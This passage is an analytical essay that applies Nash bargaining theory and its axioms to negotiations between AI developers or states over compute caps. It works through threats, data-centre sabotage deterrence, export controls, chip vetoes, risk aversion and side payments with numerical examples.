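Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two states that can either keep to an agreement that preserves the balance of power or defect and race. They find that if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the existing balance, and the first to defect has a 75% chance of winning, a perceived risk of catastrophe of around 10% can be enough to keep both states in the agreement. (If the existing balance is worth 1, and losing and catastrophe are both worth 0, then at an 11% risk defecting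 is worth 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.89, or almost exactly 1.) By the same arithmetic, the required risk rises to about a third if winning is worth twice the existing balance.

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma can depend on how the two developers value winning. In the worked model it is one, because a developer can always gain a little by exceeding one-sixth.

### Nash's theory of threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier bargaining theory to situations in which the parties can make threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the model as a game in two stages:

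1. Each party independently chooses a threat, which is what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats together determine the disagreement point.
2. The parties receive the payoffs that Nash's solution selects from that point.

A good threat hurts the rival more than it hurts the party making it. Since the final payoffs always lie on the frontier, one party can gain from a better threat only at the other's expense. Nash proved that this contest of threats has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria lead to the same final payoffs, even when the underlying race has several equilibria.

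Suppose each developer in the worked model can threaten to train a certain amount if the talks fail. The theory predicts that two identical developers with plenty of chips would each threaten to train 0.5, because at any combined total below 1, either could improve its bargaining position by threatening slightly more. The threats cancel out, so the caps are still one-sixth each, but disaster would now be certain if the talks failed, which puts the disagreement point at (0, 0).

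When the developers are unequal, threats change the deal. If developer 2 has enough chips for only 0.10 units of compute, developer 1's best threat is to train with about 0.37 units instead of the 0.30 it would choose in a race. Carrying out the threat would cut its own payoff from 0.329 to 0.322 and its rival's from 0.190 to 0.167. The threat raises developer 1's cap under the deal slightly, to about 0.252, and lowers developer 2's to about 0.081. Developer 2 then gets 0.190 from the deal, the same as in an ordinary race, so it loses nothing by refusing to believe the threat.

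The other developer would have good reason to refuse, because after a breakdown developer 1 would do better by training 0.30 than by carrying out its threat. Nash's theory assumes that the parties are committed to their threats, but *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining* (Mao, 1993) points out that such commitment is in principle voluntary. A company could try to bind itself with contracts that are expensive to cancel, and a government could make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, but either can usually get out of the commitment.

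Threats are easier to believe when the parties interact repeatedly. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) obtain Nash's outcome in an infinitely repeated game, where they find enforcing threats much less of a problem. Parties can build a reputation by carrying out small threats while they negotiate. This could work for threats to withhold chips, but not for a threat to cause a global catastrophe, because nobody can build a reputation for doing that.

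### Threats to sabotage data centres

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence regime called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under it, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing the data centres.

If both sides carried out such threats, neither could train anything. The worked model's disagreement point would be (0, 0), with neither risk of disaster nor benefits. Equal developers would again agree to caps of one-sixth each. Between unequal developers, this fallback favours the weaker one, because the stronger loses a payoff of 0.329 and the weaker only 0.190. Developer 1's cap would fall from about 0.248 to about 0.18. But if developer 1 could disable its rival without suffering retaliation, it would train alone at one-third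 and get 0.385, the highest payoff in the model, so it would have no reason to negotiate.

The strength of the sabotage threat depends on how much the parties value survival. If each developer also puts a value of 1 on avoiding disaster, mutual sabotage leaves each with 1, compared with 1.06 from racing, so sabotage would make them only slightly worse off.

States would plausibly carry out these threats. A state that expects a rival's AI to dominate it permanently has little to lose by attacking, and it would probably have the means. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, no developer can currently protect a data centre against a missile strike by a well-resourced state, and a strike would stop the work there almost at once. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that sabotage is also cheaper and more likely to succeed than trying to outrun a rival.

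The first argument against sabotage is that bombing a nuclear power's data centres could lead to nuclear war. Cyberattacks are safer, but better security may make projects resistant to them, leaving only the most dangerous option. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states at war have carried out few cyberattacks with a severe impact. They also worry that a state might bomb the wrong data centre because its rival had hidden the real project. Deterrence also fails if the other side doesn't realize it is being deterred, or doesn't believe advanced AI is important enough to start a conflict over. Better algorithms and distributed training would eventually make large data centres unnecessary, so sabotage could delay progress but not stop it permanently.

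Tan raises a different objection by comparing AGI with nuclear weapons. Suppose a first strike has probability π of disarming the enemy, costs I, and brings damage D in retaliation if it fails. It is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. If π is 10% and I is negligible, the prize must exceed nine times the damage. Likely retaliation therefore deters an attack, and more so as weapons become more destructive. Tan argues that nothing similar restrains an AGI race, because a state that has lost to a rival's AGI can no longer retaliate. This is a strong argument against relying on threats to punish a rival after it has built AGI. MAIM avoids the objection because it relies on attacking before the rival finishes, but this requires each side to know how close the other is.

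States can also discourage sabotage by threatening to retaliate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear American deterrence posture a significant gap. It recommends credible commitments to respond to attacks on AI infrastructure or the theft of models, for example with economic sanctions. If these commitments worked, they would move the disagreement point back towards an ordinary race. It also recommends making the public version less specific than the internal one. That may be sensible diplomacy, but Nash's theory assumes that each side knows exactly what the other will do.

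Threats can extract concessions even if nobody can make binding commitments. Schwarz and Sonin's *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments* models a potential aggressor that demands concessions under threat of war. A continuous stream of payments keeps the peace better than a single large one, presumably because an aggressor that has already received everything can threaten again. A state that wanted to buy off a saboteur with chips should therefore deliver them in instalments. If the parties are risk-averse, however, a self-enforcing peace agreement may be impossible.

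### Export controls and vetoes over chips

Export controls are more credible leverage than sabotage because the United States has already imposed them. The worked model represents them as a limit, c, on developer 2's chips. If c is below 0.25, developer 1 trains (1 − c)/3 in the race.

| If the talks fail | Payoff of developer 1 | Payoff of developer 2 | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race without chip limits | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% |
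| Race, developer 2 limited to 0.10 | 0.329 | 0.190 | 40% |
| Race, developer 2 limited to 0.05 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 37% |
| Mutual sabotage or mutual veto | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Tighter chip limits on developer 2 improve developer 1's bargaining position but reduce what both can gain from a deal. Without chip limits, a deal could raise both payoffs by up to 9%. The largest equal percentage gain falls to 1.4% when developer 2 is limited to 0.10, and to 0.4% at 0.05. By then developer 1 already has most of what a cap could give it, so even small costs of negotiating or verifying one might deter it. The model exaggerates this effect by treating disaster as no worse than having no AI models, but a leader that feels comfortably ahead would plausibly still be less interested in a deal.

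Relaxing the controls could serve as a side payment for a lower cap, but developer 2 would keep the chips if the agreement later broke down. Raising developer 2's limit from 0.10 to 0.25 would move the disagreement point back to (0.25, 0.25), and developer 1 would have to renegotiate from there.

A mutual veto would give the weaker side leverage. Aarne and Petrie study chips with a tamper-resistant security processor that can check, and if necessary block, what the chip computes. In the simplest arrangement, each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power by refusing to license it. They don't expect states to use the veto regularly. Its purpose is to let a lagging state press the leader to slow down or share technology. They compare this to a less explosive form of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

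The veto could be made credible by designing the chips to shut down by default. If a developer had to trigger the shutdown itself, the veto would have the same credibility problem as sabotage, because a developer that would get 0.190 from racing wouldn't want to leave itself with zero. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, the software on each chip expires after, say, three months, and the chip locks unless the participating states have jointly approved an update. Failing to agree is then enough to lock the chips, so nobody has to carry out a threat. To prevent one state from using this to extract concessions from the others, they suggest letting a majority extend the life of the existing software. With only two parties, a majority means both, so either could still let the chips lock.

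The obstacle is getting the leader to accept such chips. It would be giving its rival a switch for the leader's data centres in exchange for one it may hardly need, and both sides would have to deal with existing chips that lack the mechanism. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such guarantees demand a large sacrifice from a state that expects to pull ahead. They suggest that lagging states may therefore prefer to demand the guarantees early, while those states still have military and economic leverage.

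## Nash's solution, and why it exists and is unique

Once both developers know what would happen if negotiations broke down, Nash's solution selects a single combination of payoffs. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proved that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, most of which seem reasonable.

### What the theorem assumes

For two parties, the theorem requires a feasible set S that is closed, bounded and convex, a disagreement point d inside it, and at least one agreement that gives both parties more than d. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than d, exactly one combination of payoffs then maximizes the product

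(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

The rule that selects this combination is the only one that satisfies the axioms of efficiency, symmetry, independence of payoff scale, and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

A closed set includes its boundary. If developers in the worked model could agree on any total above one-third but not on one-third itself, they could slightly improve any deal, so there would be no best one. A bounded set contains no infinite payoffs, so the theorem doesn't cover a negotiator who places infinite value on winning. Nash justified convexity by letting the parties agree to lotteries. If they toss a coin between two deals, each party's expected payoff is halfway between its payoffs from the two, and other odds give the other points on the straight line between the deals' payoffs. The worked model doesn't need lotteries because its quarter-disc is already convex.

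Nash's solution requires a deal that benefits both parties, and there may be none even when a race is dangerous. In the earlier example of a cautious and a less cautious developer, the less cautious one preferred racing to every common cap. If the two had considered only common caps, Nash's solution would have had no deal to select.

Nash also assumed that the bargainers are rational and equally skilled, and that each knows the other's preferences completely. He assumed that neither can affect the other without its consent. This is false in an AI race, where each developer's training endangers both. The proof still works because it treats d as given, but the parties may fight over where d lies. Nash dealt with that problem in his 1953 theory of threats.

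### What the axioms mean for caps

The efficiency axiom rules out a deal, such as caps of 0.20 each, if another would give both parties more. The usual reason for the axiom is that an inefficient deal leaves room to renegotiate (Ozdaglar, 2005, *Lecture 15*). Governments can still get stuck with inefficient treaties, but Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that the theorem doesn't need this axiom. If we assume instead that both parties gain from the deal, efficiency follows from that assumption and the other three axioms.

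Symmetry gives the parties equal payoffs if swapping them leaves the bargaining problem unchanged. It depends only on payoffs, so two developers with interchangeable payoffs count as identical even if one has held back for years while the other raced. A rule of this kind can't reward past restraint unless the restraint affects someone's payoff. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that critics object to this reliance on payoffs alone, which the other well-known bargaining rules share.

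Independence of payoff scale means that changing the units of one party's payoff, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change the deal. Payoffs only represent a party's preferences, and doubling them all leaves those preferences unchanged. A developer therefore can't win a higher cap by claiming that everything matters twice as much to it.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out that the scale axiom goes further than this argument supports. In their example, two people divide 50 poker chips worth a cent each. If the chips become worth two cents to one of them, the division stays the same, although nobody has changed any units. Similarly, a developer that earns twice as much in every outcome because its market is twice as large still gets a cap of one-sixth.

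Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if the parties would pick a certain deal from a large set, they should also pick it from any smaller set that contains it, provided the disagreement point is the same. Suppose two developers would settle on one-sixth each and then learn that inspectors can't verify any cap below 0.05. This rules out some lopsided deals, but the developers should still settle on one-sixth each.

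### The proof

The product has a maximum because it changes continuously with the payoffs, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set reaches a maximum. That maximum is above zero because at least one deal gives both parties a gain.

To see why only one combination of payoffs can reach the maximum, suppose that two did, with gains of (a, b) and (a′, b′) and the same product m. One party must then gain more from the first deal and the other from the second. By convexity, the point halfway between them is also feasible, and its product is

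(a + a′)/2 × (b + b′)/2 = m − (a − a′)(b − b′)/4

The two differences have opposite signs, so this is larger than m, and m can't have been the maximum. Deals A and B from the first section, with caps of 0.18 for one developer and 0.15 for the other, are an example. Each has a product of about 0.00033, but tossing a coin between them raises the product to about 0.00048.

The rest of the proof takes any rule that satisfies the four axioms and shows that it must select Nash's deal:

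1. Rescale the payoffs so that the disagreement point becomes (0, 0) and Nash's deal becomes (1, 1). For identical developers in the worked model, this means subtracting 0.25 from each payoff and dividing by 0.022. Independence of payoff scale allows it.
2. Draw the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, which passes through (1, 1). No feasible point lies beyond it. If one did, convexity would make every point between it and (1, 1) feasible too, and the points nearest to (1, 1) would have a product above 1.
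3. Draw a large square that has one side on this line, treats the two parties alike and contains all of S. This is possible because S is bounded. The only efficient point in the square with equal payoffs is (1, 1), so by efficiency and symmetry the rule must select it there.
4. Shrink the square back to S. The deal at (1, 1) is still available, so by independence of irrelevant alternatives the rule must select it from S as well. Undoing the rescaling gives Nash's deal in the original payoffs.

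Nash's solution satisfies all four axioms. A larger gain for either party raises the product, and swapping the parties leaves it unchanged. Rescaling multiplies every deal's product by the same number, so the deals keep the same ranking. And the deal with the largest product still ranks first if some of the others are removed.

### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Much of the square in the proof consists of deals the parties could never make, yet those deals help determine the outcome of the real negotiation. Critics reject this step more often than any other.

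To see their objection, suppose two identical developers would each get zero without a deal, because either can veto the other's training. Nash's solution gives them one-sixth each. Then suppose an export control prevents developer 2 from using more than one-sixth. The original deal is still available, so Nash's solution doesn't change. But developer 2's best possible payoff has fallen from 0.385 to 0.340, while developer 1's is still 0.385. Developer 1 could reasonably claim to be in a stronger position than before.

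Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, states the general problem that the axiom keeps the outcome fixed even when losing some options shifts bargaining power. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed different axioms. As Kıbrıs explains, these axioms require that new options never hurt a party if its opponent's best possible payoff stays the same. After the export control, their solution would change the caps to 0.187 for developer 1 and 0.146 for developer 2.

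Nash defended the axiom by arguing that if two rational parties would settle on a certain deal, they should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the others, since they wouldn't have made those deals anyway. The promise shrinks their set of options but shouldn't change the result. This argument is convincing when the parties agree to give up the options, but developer 2 never agreed to the export control. A defender of Nash could reply that only S and d matter, not how S came to be small. Anyone who shares developer 1's view of the case will probably reject that reply too.

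Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* derives Nash's solution from independence of payoff scale and the Suppes–Sen principle, which replaces the disputed axiom. The principle rules out a deal if another would be better for both parties, either as it stands or after they swap places. For example, if the gains are on comparable scales, a deal that gives the parties 3 and 1 is ruled out by one that gives them 2 and 4, because swapping places would give them 4 and 2. A mediator can use this derivation to defend Nash's solution as fair without taking a position on irrelevant alternatives.

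Nakamura instead weakens the axiom, applying it only when the parties' best possible payoffs are equal both before and after options are lost. The weaker axiom would no longer protect developer 2 from the export control. Together with the other standard axioms, it leads to a family of rules that measure each payoff as a fraction of the party's best and multiply the fractions, using weights that can vary from deal to deal. Constant equal weights give Nash's solution, and putting all the weight on the party with the smaller fraction gives Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

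Nakamura also notes that the objection loses its force if the arbitrator has an independent standard of welfare, because bargaining power is then irrelevant. In that case, the scale axiom becomes the doubtful one. A mediator concerned mainly with the danger to everyone else would have such a standard, and might not want to use Nash's solution at all.

### Computing the caps

On the worked model's frontier, where u₁² + u₂² = 4/27, the product of gains is largest when

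u₁(u₁ − d₁) = u₂(u₂ − d₂)

The developer with the higher payoff therefore gets the smaller gain. For identical developers, d₁ = d₂, so their payoffs are equal and the caps are one-sixth.

If developer 2 has chips for only 0.10 and the two would otherwise race, putting their racing payoffs into the equation gives the caps of 0.248 and 0.086 mentioned earlier.

If neither could train without a deal, the disagreement point would be (0, 0), and the equation would again give both developers one-sixth. But developer 2 only has enough chips for 0.10, so it uses all of them. Developer 1's cap is then the x₁ that maximizes (0.9 − x₁)²√x₁. Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.9 − x₁ = 4x₁, so x₁ = 0.18.

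| Situation | Caps | Payoffs | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical developers, race without a deal | 0.167 and 0.167 | 0.272 and 0.272 | 33% |
| Developer 2 limited to 0.10, race without a deal | 0.248 and 0.086 | 0.332 and 0.195 | 33% |
| Developer 2 limited to 0.10, no training without a deal | 0.18 and 0.10 | 0.305 and 0.228 | 28% |

With the same chips, developer 2 gets 17% more from a deal if the alternative is that nobody trains, and developer 1 gets 8% less. Total compute also falls. Developer 2 is already using all its chips, so a deal can benefit it further only by making disaster less likely, which requires developer 1 to train less.

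Small changes in leverage also affect the deal. If one of two identical developers raises its disagreement payoff from 0.25 to 0.26, its payoff from the deal rises by about 0.005 and its rival's falls by the same amount. Lowering the rival's disagreement payoff by 0.01 has about the same effect. Almost half of any such change carries over into the deal, even though the race never happens and the total they share doesn't grow.

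Side payments would change the caps again. Nash showed that if both parties value money in the same way, they should choose the terms with the largest total payoff and then use money to equalize their gains. Suppose developer 2 is limited to 0.10 and the alternative is a race. The caps become 0.205 and 0.10, and developer 2 pays developer 1 an amount worth 0.022. Each gains 0.008 compared with racing, whereas without payments developer 1 would gain 0.003 and developer 2 would gain 0.005. The risk falls to 30%. The weaker developer pays for permission to use all its chips because returns diminish, which makes extra compute worth more to the developer that has little of it.

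### Unique payoffs and unique caps

The theorem guarantees unique payoffs, but different caps can sometimes produce the same payoffs. In the worked model this happens inside the frontier. Each developer gets 0.268 whether both caps are 0.20 or about 0.135, but the risk of disaster is 40% with the higher caps and 27% with the lower ones. The developers would be indifferent between the two, but the rest of the world would presumably prefer the lower caps.

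Each payoff on the frontier corresponds to exactly one cap, xᵢ = (3uᵢ/2)², because X(1 − X)² reaches 4/27 only when the total X is one-third. Nash's solution always lies on the frontier, so it also determines a unique set of caps for developers with plenty of chips.

A chip shortage brings back some ambiguity about the cap. If developer 2 can't use more than 0.10, caps of 0.10 and 0.30 have the same effect until it obtains more chips. Negotiators would need to write down the lower figure even if it made no difference when they signed.

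### Bargaining weights

Symmetry is hard to defend when one side negotiates better or can wait longer. Kıbrıs explains that without it, the remaining axioms lead to the weighted Nash solutions, which maximize

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂

The bargaining weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. A party with a larger weight gets more of the gains, and equal weights give Nash's original solution.

Suppose two identical developers would otherwise race, and their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The caps become 0.175 and 0.158 instead of one-sixth each. Developer 1 gains 0.029 and developer 2 gains 0.015, so one gain is nearly twice the other even though the caps hardly change. Even if developer 1 had all the weight, the caps would be 0.193 and 0.141, because developer 2 would race if it got any less. The weights affect the caps more when the developers would lose more from a breakdown. If neither could train without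 a deal, weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would give caps in the same ratio, 0.222 and 0.111.

Some pair of weights fits any efficient deal from which both parties gain, so finding weights that fit a deal does not explain it. If the developers signed a deal with caps of 0.185 and 0.148, an analyst could attribute it to a weight of 0.86 for developer 1, but this would only redescribe the deal. Weights are informative when they come from something observable, such as the negotiating procedure. Serrano (2020), in *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program*, cites a model by Harstad in which each party pledges its own contribution and all parties must then accept the full set of pledges. This model leads to weighted Nash solutions, and Harstad used it to compare the Kyoto and Paris climate agreements.

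### Risk aversion and fear of disaster

In a bargain without risky outcomes, Nash's solution favours the party that is less averse to risk. Kıbrıs illustrates this with a country that wants to join the European Union and negotiates over the tariff t it will charge on European goods. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the country's is t, and both get zero if the talks fail. Nash's solution sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country is more risk-averse, with payoff √t, the tariff falls to 1/3.

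This is because Nash's solution balances the percentage gain in payoff that each side would get by holding out for slightly better terms. If the country's payoff is t, a 1% higher tariff raises it by 1%. If the payoff is √t, the same increase raises it by only about 0.5%, so the country has less reason to hold out. Ozdaglar derives the same result for any two people dividing a dollar.

Negotiators therefore benefit from appearing less risk-averse than they are. In Kıbrıs's model, where both sides declare their own preferences, each does best by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other claims.

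Attitudes to risk affect Nash's solution even when the deal itself contains no risk, which is strange. Volij and Winter report Alvin Roth's explanation that the talks are risky because they might break down, but they object that the model includes no probability of breakdown. They then replace the usual theory of risk with one in which people distort probabilities but value each extra dollar equally. Under that theory, the parties' risk aversion does not affect how they divide the money. The usual result, that risk aversion does affect the division, seems to depend on using a single curve to represent both diminishing returns and dislike of risk, as the square root in the worked model also does.

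Risk aversion can instead raise a bargainer's share when the deal itself is risky, as Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed in 1982. Suppose two companies, each worth 1, could make a deal that brings them another 2 to share. If both are risk-neutral, each gets 1. If company 2 instead values its wealth at the square root of the amount, it gets only 0.92. But if the deal also has a 20% chance of ruining both companies, company 2 gets 1.13, because it needs better terms to accept the risk.

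Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, finds that under private information a party can be worse off when its opponent becomes more risk-averse, and that a party may want to seem more risk-averse than it is.

Any agreement that lets developers train carries some risk of disaster in the worked model, so the riskless result can't settle whether caution helps or hurts a developer. That depends largely on how dangerous the alternative is. Take again the pair in which only developer 2 puts an extra value of 1 on avoiding disaster:

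| If the talks fail | Cap on developer 1 | Cap on developer 2 | Risk under the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.237 | 0.015 | 25% |
| Neither trains | 0.044 | 0.090 | 13% |

If failure to agree leads to a race, the cautious developer gives up nearly all its compute to prevent one. If it means that nobody trains, the cautious developer is fairly content without a deal, so the other developer must accept a cap half the size of the cautious developer's. A government that fears AI more than its rival does therefore has a strong interest in ensuring that nobody can train without a deal, for example through a mutual veto over chips.

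### An algorithm for competing firms

Werner, Karimireddy and Jordan have applied Nash's solution to a neighbouring problem, how far competing firms should help each other train their models. In *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (2024), each of two firms has data that the other lacks. They can help each other by testing the rival's model on their own data and passing on the results. Customers all prefer the better model but differ in how much they would pay for quality. If the leader's model has quality q_h and the laggard's has quality q_l, their revenues at equilibrium prices are:

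- Leader: 4q_h²(q_h − q_l) / (4q_h − q_l)²
- Laggard: q_l q_h(q_h − q_l) / (4q_h − q_l)²

If the firms share everything, their models become equally good, they undercut each other until the price is zero, and neither earns any revenue. Even the laggard earns the most revenue when its model is four-sevenths as good as the leader's. If the leader's quality is 1 and the laggard improves from four-sevenths to 0.9, the leader's revenue falls from 0.146 to 0.042 and the laggard's from 0.021 to 0.009.

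The algorithm limits this improvement. In every round, the leader first trains with the laggard's help. The algorithm then calculates how much the laggard can improve without pushing the leader's revenue below its level in the previous round, and the laggard trains up to that limit. The laggard stops training for good when it reaches the quality that Nash's solution assigns it, with the firms' starting revenues as the disagreement point.

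Werner and colleagues prove that neither firm has to lose revenue in any round, and that the two models converge to Nash's solution unless the laggard's model is too good at the start. The leader has to improve gradually, because the laggard has room to improve only while the leader is still improving. In part of the proof, the leader's quality rises by at most about 3% a round. In a test on images of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per firm, both firms ended with higher revenue than when only the laggard shared.

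The paper emphasizes that the firms reach Nash's solution even though each considers only its own immediate revenue. This somewhat overstates the result, because the algorithm must be given the laggard's Nash quality in advance in order to stop there. It also relies on the firms to exchange information honestly. Nash's solution limits only the laggard and lets the leader's AI become as good as possible, because the paper's model includes no danger from better AI.

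A firm in this model defects only if its revenue falls from one round to the next. Compute caps could meet a similar condition, because two identical developers that lowered their caps together in small steps from 1/4 to 1/6 would both gain at every step. But either could then gain more by secretly training above its cap, and the algorithm does not prevent this.

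## When the uniqueness proof fails

Nash's theorem guarantees a single solution only if some deal is better than racing for both developers, the payoffs are bounded, and the feasible set is closed and convex. Closedness hardly matters in practice because negotiators round their numbers, but a negotiation over compute could violate any of the other conditions. Depending on the violation, there may be no deal to select or several, though a feasible set that isn't convex can still have a single Nash solution.

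### No acceptable deal, or no limit to the payoffs

When developer 2 in the worked model has chips for only 0.05 units of compute, a deal can raise both payoffs by at most 0.4%. If inspections lowered each developer's payoff by 0.5%, no deal would benefit both, so Nash's solution would have nothing to select. The same happens if each developer cares only about its lead over the other, because any gain for one is then an equal loss for the other.

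*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a reason to think such cases are less common than they look. Because fighting destroys part of what the sides are fighting over, there is always some agreement they all prefer to war, even if the prize can't be divided. But they lack a way to commit to it. A dangerous AI race is wasteful in much the same way. If no acceptable deal seems to exist, the likely reason is that enforcement costs too much or that the parties have ruled out some kinds of deal, such as payments.

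The proof also fails if payoffs are unbounded. In the worked model, they are bounded because the risk of disaster eventually outweighs the gains from more compute. If both developers believed that training carried no risk, and chips were unlimited, each payoff would be √xᵢ. They could then improve any deal by raising both caps, so no deal would have the largest product. In practice, the limited supply of chips prevents this.

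Infinite values are harder to dismiss, because people do talk as if they held them. A developer that puts infinite value on winning gets the same infinite expected payoff from a 1% chance as from a 99% chance, so it can't rank the deals on offer. A government that considers extinction infinitely bad must value the race and every cap that leaves some risk at minus infinity, so only a complete ban is better than the race. Bargaining theory can handle enormous finite values, but it requires each party to prefer a 1% risk to a 2% risk.

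### A short menu of treaties

Governments may end up choosing between a few drafts. Suppose one draft limits the share of compute that goes into research, which favours the leader, and another sets a single FLOP cap, which favours the laggard. Compared with racing, the first draft gives the leader a gain of 4 and the laggard a gain of 1, and the second reverses these gains. The product of the gains is 4 in both cases, so Nash's solution doesn't determine which draft to choose. Tossing a coin would give each side an expected gain of 2.5, for a product of 6.25, but the tie remains if the parties refuse to toss one.

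Exact ties are unlikely, but near-ties are also a problem. If a new estimate raised the leader's gain under the FLOP cap from 1 to 1.01, that draft's product would be 4.04 and it would win outright. A 1% revision would decide whether the laggard gains 4 or 1. Such a small revision moves the deal only slightly on a smooth convex frontier, but with a short menu it can change which draft wins, so each side has a strong incentive to dispute the other's estimates.

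The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan for slowing AI down that could lead to a dispute of this kind. Under the plan, the United States, China and others would cap their production of computing hardware and robots. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, writing in *Plan A by AI 2040*, expects the robot caps to be the hardest part to negotiate, with no obvious way to balance the two countries' interests. Limits per head of population would reduce China's lead, while the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has. The reviewer expects a complex set of compromises and suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two.

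### When the leader takes the market

The worked model's feasible set is convex because each extra unit of compute adds less benefit than the one before. That assumption may be wrong. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that AI software can spread almost instantly to all available hardware, which favours a few winners and natural monopolies. Suppose, then, that benefit grows with the square of compute, so that doubling a developer's compute quadruples its benefit. The payoff becomes:

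uᵢ = (1 − X)xᵢ²

In a race, developer 1's best choice is x₁ = 2(1 − x₂)/3, and developer 2's is x₂ = 2(1 − x₁)/3. Both conditions hold only when each developer chooses 0.4, where the risk of disaster is 80% and each payoff is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032. With equal caps of x, each payoff is (1 − 2x)x², which is largest at x = 1/3. If only one developer trains, its best choice is 2/3, which gives it a payoff of 1/3 × 4/9 ≈ 0.148 and the other developer a payoff of zero.

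| Arrangement | Compute | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff of each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.4 and 0.4 | 80% | 0.032 |
| Best equal caps | 0.333 and 0.333 | 67% | 0.037 |
| Coin toss for the sole right to train | 0.667 and 0 | 67% | 0.074 |

The coin toss is no more dangerous than equal caps and is worth twice as much, because two developers with one-third of the compute each produce half the total benefit of one developer with two-thirds.

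To see the shape of the feasible set, take the square root of each payoff and add them:

√u₁ + √u₂ = X√(1 − X)

The right-hand side is largest at X = 2/3, where it is about 0.385. The frontier therefore runs from (0.148, 0) to (0, 0.148), curving towards the origin through (0.037, 0.037). The straight line between its ends passes through (0.074, 0.074), which no pair of caps can reach, so the set is not convex. More generally, if benefit grows as compute to the power a, the set is convex if and only if a is at most 1.

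Although the failure of convexity leaves the developers with half of what they could have had, there is still only one Nash solution here. It has to lie on the frontier, where the two caps add up to two-thirds. On the frontier, both developers do at least as well as in the race only if each cap is between about 0.310 and 0.357, and within that range the product of gains has a single peak, at one-third each.

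### Lotteries, turns, joint projects and payments

Lotteries fill in the missing part of the feasible set only if the parties value gambles by their expected payoffs. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, note that researchers increasingly question this assumption. It seems especially doubtful here, since few boards or governments would stake their whole AI programme on a lottery.

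They would also have to accept the result of the toss. In Powell's model, a side that would win a war with probability p expects p(1 − d) from fighting, where d is the fraction of the prize that the war destroys. A lottery with the same odds is worth p, so both sides prefer it beforehand. But once the lottery is held, the loser has nothing, and fighting is still worth p(1 − d) to it. Likewise, the loser of the toss for compute gets zero if it keeps its word and 0.032 if it restarts the race.

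The parties could discourage the loser of the toss from racing in two ways. They could place their chips in escrow before the toss, so that the loser has little left to race with. If the loser kept chips for only 0.10 units, restarting the race would be worth 0.003 to it. Or the winner could pay the loser 0.032 for as long as it stayed out of the race. If both value the payment equally, the toss is still worth 0.074 to each of them beforehand, and the loser no longer gains by racing.

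Developers could also take turns instead of letting chance decide who trains. Suppose each developer gets one turn to train two-thirds of a unit, and keeps whatever it gains from a turn that ends safely. The first developer's turn is worth 0.148. The second gets its turn only if the first doesn't cause a disaster, so its turn is worth a third as much, or 0.049. Racing twice would give each developer about 0.038, so both prefer turns, but they would presumably fight over who goes first. A bigger worry is that the first developer won't stop when its turn ends. In a winner-take-all market, one turn may be enough to win, and Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power make promises between states break down. Shorter turns would shift less power at a time, though a turn can't be much shorter than a training run.

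In a joint project, the developers would train a single model with two-thirds of a unit of compute and share what it earns. An equal split gives each 0.074 without a coin toss, and neither developer has to shut down. If both can enjoy the benefits in full, as with a new medicine, each could get close to 0.148. But the partners would have to agree on who controls the model and prevent each other from leaving with a copy. They would also have to sell it together, because in Werner and colleagues' model of competing firms, two firms with equally good AI undercut each other until neither earns anything. Competition authorities might not allow two leading companies to sell as one, and military benefits would be even harder to share.

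Side payments reach the same payoffs more directly. One developer trains with two-thirds and pays the other 0.074 to stay out. This requires both to value money at about the same rate, which is plausible for companies but less so for governments worried about domination. *Nash bargaining for log-convex problems* (Qin, Shi and Tan, 2015) notes that open payments between rival firms may be too risky because of antitrust scrutiny. A treaty could authorize such payments, but their timing would still be a problem. A developer paid in advance could resume training, and one promised money later would depend on the goodwill of a rival that had become much more powerful.

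### Tradable permits for compute

Permits let developers make side payments through a market. A regulator sets a total and hands out or sells rights to parts of it, which developers then trade. In the version of the model where the leader takes the market, suppose each developer starts with permits for one-third. If developer 1 buys all of developer 2's permits, its payoff before payment rises from 0.037 to 0.148, while developer 2's falls from 0.037 to zero. Any price between 0.037 and 0.111 therefore benefits both. At 0.074, their payoffs are equal, as they would be with the side payment.

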